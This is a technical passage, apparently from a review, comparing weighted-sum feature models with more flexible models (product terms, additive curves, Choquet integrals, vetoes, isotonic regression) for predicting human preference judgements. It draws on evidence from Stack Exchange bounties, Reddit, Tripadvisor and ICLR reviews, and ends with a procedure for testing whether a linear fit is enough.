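If the best weighted sum has a correlation of 0.6 with people's ratings, and the features correlate with each other at 0.5, the equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.6 × 0.96, or about 0.58, with the ratings. Go and colleagues fitted 14 weights to GPT-3.5's scores. If each pair of their features correlated at 0.5 (an assumed figure), an equally weighted sum would correlate at 0.97 with their original sum.

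Fitted weights also contain sampling error, which equal weights avoid. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, summarizing Dawes, wrote that an equally weighted formula is likely to predict new cases as accurately as a regression that was optimal for the original sample (quoted in Cook, 2013, *Robustness of equal weights*). Someone using equal weights must still choose relevant features, put them on comparable scales and know whether a higher score on each is better.

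Weights matter more when features are negatively correlated. With only correctness and detail, weighted 0.5 and 0.2, the fitted sum and an equally weighted sum correlate at 0.97 if the two features have a correlation of 0.5, but at 0.80 if it is −0.5. Preference data may contain many pairs with this trade-off, where one answer is more accurate and the other more detailed.

A sum can also approximate many interactions. The minimum rule is an example, because the lower of two scores is their average minus half the gap between them:

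min(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2

If the two scores usually rise and fall together, the gap between them is small and their average determines most of the lower score. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, the average explains 73% of the variance in the lower score when the two are unrelated, 89% when they correlate at 0.5, and 96% when they correlate at 0.8. Noise in people's ratings makes the remaining difference harder to detect. If people judge by the lower score, half the variance in their ratings is noise, and the scores correlate at 0.5, then the lower score explains 50% of the variance and the average explains about 45%.

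This is a good reason to expect sums to work, but Dawes studied a different task. He compared sums with experts at predicting outcomes such as students' grades. If an admissions officer's reasoning doesn't improve the forecast, a sum can predict better without imitating it. A preference model is supposed to imitate its judges, so it has to learn any interactions in their reasoning.

### Adding flexibility one step at a time

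Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They built 42 prediction tasks from records of real choices, such as which stories Reddit users upvoted and which answers won bounties (rewards that users offer for good answers) on Math Stack Exchange and Stack Overflow. Automatic search methods proposed criteria for each task, and a language model or a program then scored every text on those criteria.

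For three tasks, the researchers fitted increasingly flexible models to the same scores. The first was linear, and the second was an additive model with a spline, or smooth curve, for each criterion. The rest were collections of small decision trees, which apply yes-or-no tests to the scores. A tree of depth two applies up to two tests in a row, so it can represent an interaction between two criteria. Deeper trees can represent interactions among more criteria.

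The table gives the ROC-AUC (0.5 is chance) on texts that the researchers held out of the fitting.

| Model | Math bounties | Stack Overflow bounties | Story upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.717 | 0.772 | 0.658 |
| Additive with curves | 0.718 | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Trees of depth two | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.655 |
| Trees of depth four | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.643 |
| Trees of depth six | 0.720 | 0.776 | 0.639 |
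| Number of texts | 23,972 | 23,498 | 6,600 |
| Number of criteria | 59 | 85 | 60 |

Curves and pairwise interactions together added 0.003 on the maths task and 0.004 on Stack Overflow. On the stories, the linear model was the most accurate, and deeper trees did worse, probably because they fitted noise in a smaller dataset. Spangher and colleagues report that pairwise interactions added 0.002 or less on all three tasks, though the gains they list for Stack Overflow differ by up to 0.002 from those implied by the levels in the table.

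On the two bounty tasks, neural networks scored slightly below the linear model. A combination of all the models reached 0.723 and 0.779, but its lead over the standard set of trees was no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

A criterion's weight may also depend on the type of text. To test this, the researchers sorted texts into groups by their scores and fitted a separate model to each group. The ROC-AUC fell from 0.670 to 0.612 for stories and from 0.646 to 0.619 for peer-review decisions. The researchers attribute the drop partly to each group having only a fraction of the data. In eight tasks with known subfields, such as story genres or government agencies, separate models also did not beat a shared one.

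The exception was the task of identifying which Reddit posts moderators had removed. A single model fitted to four forums for longer posts scored only 0.606, while models fitted to one forum each scored between 0.696 and 0.837. The figures are not fully comparable, because the shared model also has to rank posts from different forums against one another. Still, Spangher and colleagues conclude that the forums differed in which criteria mattered. A preference model that uses one set of weights for poems, legal questions and computer code could have the same problem.

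### What the criteria leave out

A model that reads the whole text can use qualities that no criterion measures. Spangher and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the texts and people's choices, much as developers build a standard preference model. They call its lead over the criteria-based model the "articulability gap", because it is the part of people's shared preferences that their written criteria don't capture.

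| Task | Criteria only | Full text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math bounties | 0.714 | 0.738 | 0.024 |
| Stack Overflow bounties | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.024 |
| Story upvotes | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.127 |

The criteria-only figures differ slightly from those above because the researchers split the data differently. Even the smaller gaps are about 12 times the largest gain from pairwise interactions. The full-text model led on nearly all of the 42 tasks, but there was no gap on expert lists of the best stories.

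Most of the full-text model's advantage came from information missing from the criteria. If it came only from combining the same criteria in a more complex way, a flexible model should reproduce the full-text model's scores from the criteria. The researchers tried this on 12 tasks, and the median rank correlation between the reproduced and real scores was only 0.56. For the stories, they gave the criteria-based model one more input, the part of the full-text score that the criteria could not reproduce. This raised its ROC-AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, closing 85% of the gap with the full-text model.

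Some of that information may have little to do with quality. A story's posting time and place in the thread predicted upvotes with a ROC-AUC of 0.829, better than the text did, and the text may contain clues to both. When the researchers compared only stories posted at similar points in a thread, the gap shrank by about 30%.

Adding criteria helped, but the gains were limited. For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the ROC-AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the researchers estimate that further searching would raise it only to 0.668. They also had a language model write new criteria from the texts with the largest gaps, but these helped no more than criteria written from randomly selected texts.

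Some missing features require knowledge that an extractor doesn't have. One task was to predict which academic papers would be cited most for their year and venue. A paper's novelty depends on other papers, which an extractor that reads one paper at a time can't see. Adding information about how often similar papers had been cited raised the criteria-based model's ROC-AUC from 0.627 to 0.746, compared with 0.884 for the full-text model. This test used only 478 papers, but the gain is far larger than any gain from interactions elsewhere.

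Much of what the criteria miss can be put into words. A model trained on 60-word descriptions of the stories, which a language model wrote without knowing how readers had voted, scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for a model trained on the full stories. The descriptions recovered about three quarters of the full-story model's advantage over the criteria. Unlike a fixed list of criteria applied to every story, a short description can record what is distinctive about each one.

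These results seem to contradict Go and colleagues, whose compositional model beat a fine-tuned one. But they fine-tuned a smaller, older language model, and they judged each model by how well it selected new responses. The bounty and upvote tests instead measure how well a model predicts people's choices between existing texts. On that kind of test, Movva and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model beat a list of features.

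### Hotel guests and conference reviewers

The best evidence against weighted sums comes from reviews in which people scored the features themselves. On Tripadvisor, guests rate a hotel overall and on six criteria: value, rooms, location, cleanliness, service and sleep quality. Kitch and Shah used 332,349 such reviews from 2019 to compare a linear regression with a flexible function whose only constraint is that it never decreases when a criterion's rating increases.

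Kitch and Shah measured each model's mean squared error on new reviews and divided it into two parts. The part they call irreducible error arises because guests who gave identical scores on all six criteria still gave different overall ratings, and no function of those scores can predict the difference. The rest is reducible, because a better function would remove it.

| Model | Total error | Irreducible | Reducible |
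|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.245 | 0.204 | 0.041 |
| Flexible function | 0.217 | 0.204 | 0.013 |

The flexible function lowered the total error by 12% and the reducible error by 69%. Taking square roots converts the errors into stars. The typical error in predicting one guest's rating fell from 0.49 to 0.47 stars, which hardly matters. The typical error in estimating the average rating for a given set of scores fell from about 0.20 to 0.11 stars, which matters more to someone studying what guests value. Results were similar for business travellers, couples and families, with reducible error falling by 54% to 61%.

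Kitch and Shah estimated the irreducible error by fitting the best possible function to the test reviews, so the true error is probably a little higher. A higher value would lower both reducible errors by the same amount and make the relative improvement larger.

The hotel data show that the linear model was wrong, but they don't show that guests' criteria interact, because the flexible function allows both curves and interactions and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Since the effects of single criteria levelled off near five stars, an additive model with curves might have given much of the same improvement.

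The 75,859 ICLR 2026 reviews provide more direct evidence for interactions. Reviewers scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and chose an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. In Kitch and Shah's fitted function, one more point on a criterion raised the overall rating by about 0.4 when the other two scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4.

Kitch and Shah also tested linearity directly. Their fitting method has a penalty that pulls the function towards a weighted sum, and they tried strengths from zero, which leaves the function free to be nonlinear, to infinity, which forces it to be linear. Error on held-out reviews was lowest with no penalty and highest with an infinite one. They conclude that reviewers don't use a weighted sum.

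### A sum passed through a curve

The ICLR test rejects a plain weighted sum, but reviewers might still add up the three criterion scores and then convert the total into a rating nonlinearly. For example, the overall rating might rise by 0.4 for each point in the total up to 8 and by 1.2 for each point after that.

| Scores on the other two criteria | Total as the remaining criterion goes from 1 to 4 | Effect of each extra point |
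|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 5 to 8 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
| 3 and 3 | 7 to 10 | 0.4, 1.2, 1.2 |
| 4 and 4 | 9 to 12 | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 |

This invented rule roughly reproduces the pattern Kitch and Shah found, even though each criterion always adds the same amount to the total. The apparent interaction comes entirely from the conversion, so a change of scale removes it.

The difference matters because the curve doesn't change the order of the papers. If all 64 combinations of scores were equally common, a linear regression on ratings from this rule would have a typical error of 0.45 points, but it would never rank a paper above one with a higher true rating. A conference that only wanted a ranking could therefore use the sum without losing accuracy.

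The rating scale could produce such a curve. The numbers from 0 to 10 are labels for recommendations, and the step from 2 to 4 may not mean the same as the step from 6 to 8. A reviewer who has decided to reject a paper may also see little point in choosing carefully between the lowest ratings. On Tripadvisor, the five-star limit would have the opposite effect. A guest who already gives five stars can't give a higher rating for better service, so ratings would level off even if enjoyment kept rising.

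A test of preferential independence can distinguish a real interaction from a sum passed through a rising curve. Suppose that, among well-presented papers, those with 3 for soundness and 2 for contribution have a higher average rating than those with 2 for soundness and 3 for contribution. If the order reverses among poorly presented papers, no sum passed through a rising curve can explain the ratings. The ICLR data average more than 1,000 reviews for each of the 64 combinations of the three scores, so the common combinations should allow a precise test.

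In an earlier ICLR dataset of 27,857 human reviews from 2024, the effect of presentation on the overall rating was close to linear, whether the other two scores were both 2 or both 3. For GPT-4o's reviews of the same papers, the curve flattened as presentation improved when the other scores were 2, but steepened when they were 3. Kitch and Shah treat this comparison as a case study and don't draw firm conclusions from it. If the pattern is real, a weighted sum that fits people's judgements adequately could fit a model judge's less well.

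### Why the studies reached different results

Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measured success. ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike squared error, it doesn't reflect an interaction that would disappear if the total were passed through an increasing curve. Logistic regression also applies one such curve, the sigmoid, to turn its sum into a probability. For both reasons, the ICLR pattern could coexist with the tiny gains that Spangher and colleagues measured.

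The source of the scores matters too. Reviewers scored a paper's soundness themselves, and their overall rating presumably depended on their view of it. But a reviewer who has already decided on a rating may adjust the criterion scores to match, so the fitted function may describe how people fill in a form as well as how they judge. In the bounty and story tasks, a language model or a program scored the texts without knowing what readers thought of them. Readers couldn't adjust those scores to fit their decisions, but the scores may miss what readers noticed.

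Errors in the scores hide interactions more than they hide separate effects. Suppose a share r of the variance in each feature score reflects the true quality and the rest is random error. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the scores can account for a share r of each separate effect but only r² of the effect of a product of two features. With r at 0.5, they can account for half of each separate effect but only a quarter of the interaction.

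Spangher and colleagues measured how closely scores agreed when they reworded the criteria. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median was 0.84 for stories and 0.62 for ICLR papers. If r were 0.84, about 71% of a pairwise interaction would remain, so inconsistent scoring alone probably can't explain why interactions added nothing for the stories. Even consistent scores, though, could measure something different from what readers saw.

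The choice of criteria may also have favoured a sum. Spangher and colleagues selected them with sparse regression, which drops weak predictors. A criterion whose effect changes sign, as the effect of detail might, could have an average effect near zero and be dropped before the comparison. Other criteria, like helpfulness, are holistic and may already contain an interaction. One of the strongest for mathematics is a "brief, inevitable, clear argument". The gain from interactions was small with these criteria but might be larger with others.

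Finally, interactions are easier to find when there are few features. ICLR's three criteria form three pairs, and there were 75,859 reviews. The 59 criteria for maths bounties form 1,711 pairs, and there were 23,972 texts. Kitch and Shah show the effect of sample size by simulating judges who follow the minimum rule on two criteria. The linear model's error in estimating the rule was about 1.2 times that of their flexible method with 50 ratings, but more than 13 times with 1,000, because the linear model had stopped improving at around 400.

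These differences explain how a weighted sum can describe the judges poorly and still predict their choices well. Kitch and Shah similarly suggest that linear regression may be enough to predict overall scores from noisy data, but that a more flexible model could substantially help someone who wants to learn the judges' rule or apply it to a task such as ranking papers.

### When a small average loss matters

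A model can lose little accuracy across a whole dataset but a lot in a few cases. The judges described earlier prefer the more detailed of two correct answers 73% of the time and the less detailed of two wrong answers 73% of the time. If 95% of the pairs contain two correct answers, a model with one weight for detail always predicts that the judges will prefer the more detailed answer, even when both answers are wrong.

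| Pairs | Accuracy with one weight for detail | Accuracy with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct answers (95%) | 73% | 73% |
| Two wrong answers (5%) | 27% | 73% |
| All pairs | 70.7% | 73% |

The interaction adds only 2.3 points overall, but without it the model mispredicts most pairs of wrong answers. If such pairs made up 1% of the data, leaving out the interaction would lose less than half a point overall, which is easy to mistake for noise. The small gains in the bounty and story tasks are therefore consistent with either a rare but strong interaction or no interaction.

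Small errors also matter more when the options are close. In Kitch and Shah's simplified model of ICLR's decisions, about 30% of the decisions would have flipped if one randomly chosen reviewer of each paper had changed their rating by one level. Spangher and colleagues found something similar when they used their models to pick one answer to each question on Math Stack Exchange. The gap in ROC-AUC between the full-text and criteria-based models was smaller for predicting which answer the asker accepted than for predicting votes. Yet relying on the criteria lowered the rate of correct picks by about 7 percentage points for accepted answers but only about 1 point for votes.

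A developer deciding whether to add an interaction should therefore look beyond overall accuracy. The most useful comparison is on pairs where that interaction is plausible, such as two wrong answers that differ in detail. If the dataset has too few of these pairs, the developer can write more and ask people to judge them. This is likely to reveal more than adding every possible interaction and checking whether overall accuracy rises.

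## Models that allow interactions and stay readable

A developer who finds that detail helps correct answers and harms wrong ones needs a model that can represent this interaction. A neural network can, but an overseer can't read its rule. Several models fall between a neural network and a weighted sum in flexibility and readability. The table gives their size for 14 features, each scored in whole numbers from 1 to 10.

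| Model | Numbers to fit | Can detail help correct answers and harm wrong ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 14 | No |
| Weighted sum with all 91 products of two features | 105 | Yes |
| A curve for each feature | Up to 126 | No |
| Curves, plus tables for ten pairs of features | Up to 936 | Yes, if one table covers correctness and detail |
| Choquet integral with pairs | 105 | No |
| Weighted sum with one veto | 15 | No |
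| Separate weights for five kinds of prompt | 70 | No |
| One value for each combination of marks, never decreasing | Up to 40,000 for 20,000 judgements | No |

A weighted sum with one added product can represent the reversal, but the largest model in the table can't, so size alone isn't enough.

### Adding a product

A product term multiplies two of a response's feature scores and gives the result its own weight:

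S = Σ wₖfₖ + Σ vⱼₖfⱼfₖ

Suppose an answer's score is u = 2c − d + 2cd, where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and d is 1 if it is detailed and 0 if it is brief.

| Answer | 2c | −d | 2cd | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and detailed | 2 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Correct and brief | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong and brief | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong and detailed | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Detail adds 1 to the score of a correct answer and subtracts 1 from the score of a wrong one. This matches the earlier example, where judges chose the more detailed answer 73% of the time when both answers were correct and 27% of the time when both were wrong.

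It is easy to compute the product wrongly. Developers often store each judgement as a row of feature differences, and multiplying two columns of that table looks like the obvious way to add an interaction. But training a preference model is logistic regression on the difference between two whole scores, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, so the product has to be part of each response's score before the subtraction. The correct term is

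c_A d_A − c_B d_B

and not (c_A − c_B)(d_A − d_B). If both answers are correct and only A is detailed, the correct term is 1. The product of the differences is 0, because the answers don't differ in correctness, so the model can't learn anything about detail from the pairs that show its effect most clearly.

The wrong term also fails when the responses swap places. Both differences change sign, so their product stays the same, and the model's probabilities for "A over B" and "B over A" no longer add up to 100%.

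The correct interaction term equals the pair's average correctness times its difference in detail, plus its average detail times its difference in correctness. A developer who has kept only the differences can't compute those averages and has to go back to the original scores.

Including all 91 products takes much more data. By the approximation used earlier for the compositional model, 10,000 judgements leave a typical error of 0.07 in the log-odds with 14 weights and 0.20 with 105. With 105 weights, reducing the error to 0.07 would take 75,000 judgements. If none of the products mattered, a test at the usual 5% level would still pick out four or five of them by chance. It is safer to choose a few products in advance, for reasons the developer can state.

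On the evidence so far, adding the product of every pair of features rarely helps. Spangher and colleagues tried products of pairs as one way to combine their written criteria, and accuracy on new texts did not change.

### The weight on detail after adding a product

When the model includes the product cd, the weight on d is the effect of detail when c = 0. The meaning of c = 0 depends on how the developer codes correctness. The table shows the same score u under three codings.

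| Coding of correctness | Weight on detail | What the weight measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong 0, correct 1 | −1 | Effect in a wrong answer |
| Wrong −1, correct 1 | 0 | Effect halfway between wrong and correct |
| Average subtracted, with 80% of answers correct | 0.6 | Effect at average correctness |

All three versions make the same prediction for every pair, but an overseer who looked only at the weight on detail could conclude that judges dislike detail, ignore it or like it, depending on the version. Detail therefore no longer has a single "importance". With a penalty on large weights, the choice of coding can also affect the fit, because the penalty differs across the three versions.

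The whole effect of detail, −1 + 2c, is the useful quantity to read, where c is correctness. If correctness ranges from 0 to 1, detail starts to help when correctness passes 0.5. An overseer can check that threshold against examples, and it doesn't depend on how the features are coded.

### Curves for single features and tables for pairs

An additive model replaces each constant weight with a curve:

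S = s₁(f₁) + s₂(f₂) + … + s₁₄(f₁₄)

With ten possible marks, each feature's curve has at most nine steps, so 14 features need at most 126 parameters. Smoothing usually makes the effective number much smaller. An overseer can look at each curve and see, for example, that detail stops helping after 7 out of 10.

*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared such a model with a small neural network. Ten prompted language models scored responses on features such as truthfulness and clarity. Another language model, playing one of 14 characters such as a child or a professor, gave each response an overall score. The researchers held out a fifth of the 2,000 responses for testing.

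The additive model explained 57.5% of the variance in the overall scores and the neural network 57.8%. When the researchers averaged the 14 characters' scores, the figures were 69.5% and 69.0%. The neural network could model interactions, but this gave it almost no advantage, at least with simulated judges and this little data. It is less clear how much the curves helped. The linear baseline explained 54.4%, but it rescaled a single number instead of fitting ten weights, so part of the additive model's improvement over it may come from weighting the features separately.

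Sprejer and colleagues ranked features by how statistically significant their curves were, and harmlessness ranked among the least important. But significance measures how sure we can be that a curve isn't flat, so if few responses were harmful, harmlessness would rank low even if the judges cared about it a great deal. The difference in the curve's height between a harmful and a harmless response would be more informative.

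An explainable boosting machine, a method developed at Microsoft Research, adds selected pairs of features:

S = Σ sₖ(fₖ) + Σ sⱼₖ(fⱼ, fₖ)

It builds each curve from many small decision trees, working on one feature at a time. It then ranks pairs of features by how much they would reduce the remaining error and learns a table of values for the top-ranked pairs. The developer chooses how many pairs to include, and the overseer can view each table as a heat map. A table for two ten-mark features has 100 cells and adds 81 numbers to the two curves, so ten such tables add 810.

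Readers need both the curves and the tables to see a feature's full effect, because a table by convention holds only what is left after the model has accounted for the average effect of each feature. If the four kinds of answer scored by u are equally common, the average effect of detail is zero and its curve is flat. The table then contains the whole effect of detail, adding 0.5 to correct detailed answers and wrong brief ones, and subtracting 0.5 from the other two kinds.

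Standard software for these models expects one row of features per case. Giving it rows of feature differences repeats the mistake of multiplying differences rather than subtracting products. The software must instead apply the same curves and tables to each response and then subtract the results.

The models Spangher and colleagues tried on their criteria included boosted trees, which are built in a similar way. The trees' predictions on new texts were no more accurate than those of logistic regression.

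### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, the study of choices between options with several merits. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (2023) describes it as the field's most studied model of interacting criteria. It uses a "capacity", which, as *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria* (2019) explains, measures the importance of every subset of the criteria. Fourteen features have 16,384 subsets, far too many to fit, so in practice analysts often allow only single features and pairs:

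S = Σ mₖfₖ + Σ mⱼₖ min(fⱼ, fₖ)

This version needs one number for each feature and one for each pair, 105 in all, and they add up to 1. The pair terms lie between −1 and 1, according to *Robust stochastic sorting with interacting criteria hierarchically structured* (2020). A positive pair term adds credit when an answer does well on both features. A negative one reduces the combined credit for the two, which suits overlapping features such as readability and ease of understanding.

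The table compares two invented settings with an equally weighted average.

| Correctness and clarity | Average | Singles 0.2 and 0.2, pair 0.6 | Singles 0.8 and 0.8, pair −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 and 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

If the single terms are 0 and the pair term is 1, the formula becomes the minimum rule, which a weighted sum can't reproduce.

*Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model* (2013) uses pairwise judgements as linear constraints on the model's parameters. If the judges prefer A to B, the parameters must give A the higher score. Researchers have also built the Choquet integral into logistic regression, which suits noisy judges better but needs an extra parameter for how decisive the judges are.

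The Choquet integral has three drawbacks as a preference model. It takes the minimum of marks on different features, so a 6 for clarity must mean as much as a 6 for correctness. It also assumes that a higher mark never lowers the score, so it can't represent cases where more detail makes a wrong answer worse. Finally, more than one set of interacting pairs may fit the same judgements. *Robust stochastic sorting* searches for the smallest set that can reproduce somebody's preferences, and notes that there may be several. An overseer who sees an interaction between correctness and clarity should check whether another pair would explain the judgements equally well.

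The Choquet integral is likely to add more accuracy when features trade off against each other than when they rise and fall together, because in the second case a plain average already comes close to the minimum rule.

### Vetoes and orders of priority

A veto rejects any response below a threshold on one feature and ranks the rest by their weighted sum:

S = Σ wₖfₖ if safety is at least t; otherwise reject

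Each veto adds one number, t, to the model, and an overseer can see which rule rejected a response. Developers can set t themselves and test it on examples written for that purpose.

The extractor can also contain a veto. Sprejer and colleagues instructed their truthfulness judge to give at most 0.9 out of 4 to any response with a demonstrably false core claim, however accurate the rest was. The fitted curve for truthfulness doesn't show this rule, so an overseer also has to read the extractor's instructions.

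A lexicographic rule compares features in a fixed order of priority, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter, then their second. If safety comes first and correctness second, the rule picks the safer response and considers correctness only when the two are equally safe. It has no weights, and a single feature explains each decision. But later features rarely affect the choice. If a fifth of pairs tie on each feature independently, the fourth feature decides fewer than 1% of pairs.

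Treating small differences as ties gives later features more influence but can create cycles in the predicted preferences. For example, a model might rank two responses by safety if their safety scores differ by at least two marks, and by quality otherwise.

| Response | Safety | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

B beats A on quality and C beats B on quality, but A beats C on safety. Sorting the safety marks into fixed bands avoids this cycle. With bands of 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10, A comes first because only A is in the top band, and C comes second because it beats B on quality.

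Judges will sometimes break any strict rule, and a model that gave their choice a probability of zero would have an infinite log-loss. The model therefore needs an error rate. If judges depart from the order in 5% of pairs, the model should give the predicted choice a probability of 95%.

Rules like these seem most promising where people already decide by rule, as moderators of the Reddit forum r/Jokes do when they enforce its posted rules. Spangher and colleagues used written criteria to predict which posts the moderators removed, and reached a ROC-AUC of 0.904, close to the 0.923 they reached using the full text. The result supports using named criteria to predict such decisions, but they combined the criteria with a flexible model, so it isn't a test of a veto or a fixed order.

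### Weights that depend on the prompt

Another approach keeps the weighted sum but lets the weights change with the prompt x:

S(x, y) = Σ wₖ(x) fₖ(x, y)

ArmoRM, a preference model from 2024, scored responses on 19 named attributes and used a small neural network, called a gating network, to set the weights for each prompt. An overseer can print the weights for any one prompt, but can't check them for every prompt that users might write. The gating network also adds many parameters, since even a single layer that turns a prompt representation of 4,096 numbers into 14 weights has 57,358.

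More recent work makes the weights less direct. *VRM* (2026) infers one set of hidden variables from the prompt alone and another from the prompt and response together, and a decoder turns both into a score. Training raises the probability of the judges' choices and penalizes hidden variables that stray too far from a distribution chosen in advance. The penalty limits overfitting, but an overseer still has to work out what the hidden variables mean, whereas a weight on a named feature at least has a label.

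Prompt-dependent weights can't make detail help correct answers and harm wrong ones, because the model applies the same weights to every answer to a given prompt.

Spangher and colleagues tested models whose weights depend on the context. One task was to predict which public comments on proposed regulations received a reply from a US government agency. Adding the agency's identity to the model raised the ROC-AUC from 0.796 to 0.827. But reply rates ranged from 39% to 89% across agencies, so the model could score well from those rates alone. Within single agencies, the same change took the ROC-AUC from 0.772 to 0.768, and fitting a separate model for each agency lowered it to 0.691. Agency models pulled halfway towards the shared model recovered some of the loss but never outperformed the shared model.

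Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids the false gain, because anything that depends only on the prompt cancels, but the loss from splitting the data remains.

In forum moderation, by contrast, a shared model of removals from five humour forums reached 0.714, while models fitted to one forum each reached between 0.727 and 0.802. A developer could therefore start with separate weights for a few broad kinds of prompt, such as code and fiction, and pull each set towards the shared weights unless the data clearly support a difference.

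### A flexible function pulled towards a weighted sum

The flexible function that Kitch and Shah fitted to hotel and conference reviews is a form of isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher mark never lowers the overall rating. With few ratings, isotonic regression tends to fit noise, so they add a penalty for departing from a linear function g:

minimise (1/N) Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (λ/M) Σ (f(x) − g(x))²

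The first sum runs over the N ratings yⱼ, and the second over the M different combinations of marks in the data. The functions f and g are fitted together. λ sets the strength of the penalty, from zero, which means no penalty, to infinity, which gives a linear function.

Suppose a combination's neighbours don't constrain it, its ratings average 0.2, the linear function gives it 0.4, and λ is 1. If the combination has the average number of ratings, f is 0.3, halfway between the two. If it has four times as many, f is 0.24. So f departs most from the linear function where the ratings provide the most evidence against it.

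The full algorithm has four steps.

1. Put three quarters of the ratings in a training set and the rest in a validation set.
2. Fit the function with 20 values of λ: zero, infinity, and the powers of two from 1/512 to 256.
3. Limit the fitted values to the allowed range. Give each combination that didn't occur in training the midpoint of the values that its neighbours allow, or the linear prediction if λ is infinite.
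4. Choose the λ with the lowest validation error, then fit again using all the data.

Kitch and Shah prove two guarantees for the version before the final refit. If the true rule is linear, the worst-case error is at most a constant times that of linear regression, where the constant grows slowly with the number of λ values. If the true rule is any non-decreasing function and every combination can occur, the error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate.

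The second guarantee is less useful when there are many features. With d features, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving it takes 8 times as much data with three features and 16,384 times as much with 14. The assumption that higher marks never hurt also helps less with more features. If 14 scores are unrelated, the chance that one of two responses is better on all of them is about 1 in 8,000, so the assumption doesn't directly determine which response ranks higher in most pairs.

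In simulations with two features, about half of the fits selected a λ between zero and infinity. On the Tripadvisor reviews, the method's reducible error was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for a neural network and 0.023 for boosted trees that were also constrained never to decrease. Kitch and Shah caution that these differences may not be statistically significant. Their comparisons with linear regression on ICLR reviews from 2023 to 2025 were inconclusive too, though the largest of those datasets had 46,748 reviews and only three criteria.

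An overseer can read the whole function as a table of 64 values when there are three criteria marked from 1 to 4. A table for 14 features would be too large to read, so the method suits a few broad features better than a long list. It also can't represent a feature that sometimes lowers the score, unless the developer drops the constraint for that feature.

The method fits ratings, but a developer could adapt it to pairwise judgements by replacing the squared error with the log-loss on f(A) − f(B). The problem would still be convex because the log-loss is convex in the values of f, but the two guarantees would need new proofs.

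### Shapley values and effect plots

When a model has no weights to read, an overseer can use the Shapley values described earlier, which measure how much each feature helps the model predict:

sᵢ = Σ [|T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every subset T that leaves out feature i, and v is the negative prediction error of a model that uses only the features in the subset. On the ICLR 2026 reviews, Kitch and Shah found that contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's predictive power, followed by soundness and presentation. The calculation needs one model per subset, so three criteria required eight models and fourteen would require 16,384. Developers therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of subsets.

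A Shapley value has no sign and can make an important interaction look trivial. Suppose the four kinds of answer scored by u are equally common. Their scores of 3, 2, 0 and −1 have a variance of 2.5. Knowing only whether an answer is correct removes 2.25 of that variance, knowing only whether it is detailed removes none, and knowing both removes all of it. Averaged over the two orders of learning them, correctness gets 2.375 and detail gets 0.125, or 5% of the credit, even though adding detail changes every answer's score by one point.

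Shapley values can also give credit to a feature that judges don't care about if it overlaps with one they do. If judges care only about detail, and length correlates with detail at 0.8, length alone explains 64% of the variance. Length adds nothing once detail is in the model, so its Shapley value is the average of 64% and 0, or 32%.

An effect plot, like the hotel curves that varied one criterion at a time, shows the direction of a feature's effect, which a Shapley value can't. For u, the line for detail rises if the answer is correct and falls if it is wrong. Averaging the two lines would hide this, because the average is flat if half of the answers are correct and rises by 0.6 if 80% are. It is better to draw separate lines for low and high values of the other feature.

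A plot can also show combinations that never occur, such as a completely unhelpful answer with full marks for relevance and detail. Predictions for these combinations come from the model's assumptions rather than from judgements. Kitch and Shah leave gaps in their ICLR plots where a criterion score didn't appear in training.

### Deciding whether a linear fit is enough

Researchers often skip testing whether a linear model is appropriate. Kitch and Shah cite a 2025 survey by Jones and colleagues, which found that only 15 of 83 health papers that should have run this test did so directly.

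Ramsey's RESET, a common test from 1969, adds powers of the model's fitted values to the regression and checks whether they improve the fit. For pairwise judgements, the developer would square each response's fitted score and add the difference between the two squares as a predictor. The test can detect that preference depends on a nonlinear function of the weighted sum, which may not matter if the developer only needs a ranking. But it can miss an interaction that reverses a feature's effect. If correct and wrong answers are equally common, the fitted weight on detail in the example is zero, so the fitted scores and their squares contain no information about detail.

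The following procedure combines a general check with a search for particular failures.

1. Decide what the model is for. Ranking responses, predicting probabilities and explaining the judges' rule tolerate different errors. Before looking at the results, write down the interactions that would matter most, such as correctness with detail.
2. Hold out a test set, split by prompt, and by annotator too if the model has to work for new ones.
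3. Fit the weighted sum, then a model with curves, then one with the chosen products. Compute each product for each response before subtracting. Also fit a flexible model, such as boosted trees, to estimate how much there is to gain. It too must score each response and subtract.
4. Compare the models' log-loss on the same test pairs, and estimate the uncertainty of the difference by resampling whole prompts. If curves account for the whole gain, there is no need for interactions.
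5. Test each interaction on the list directly. One hundred judgements of wrong answers that differ only in detail give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, enough to distinguish a 27% preference for detail from indifference. A random sample of preference data might need thousands of pairs to include that many.
6. Refit the model on resamples of the data. Keep a product only if its effect has a stable direction and improves either the overall fit or the targeted test.
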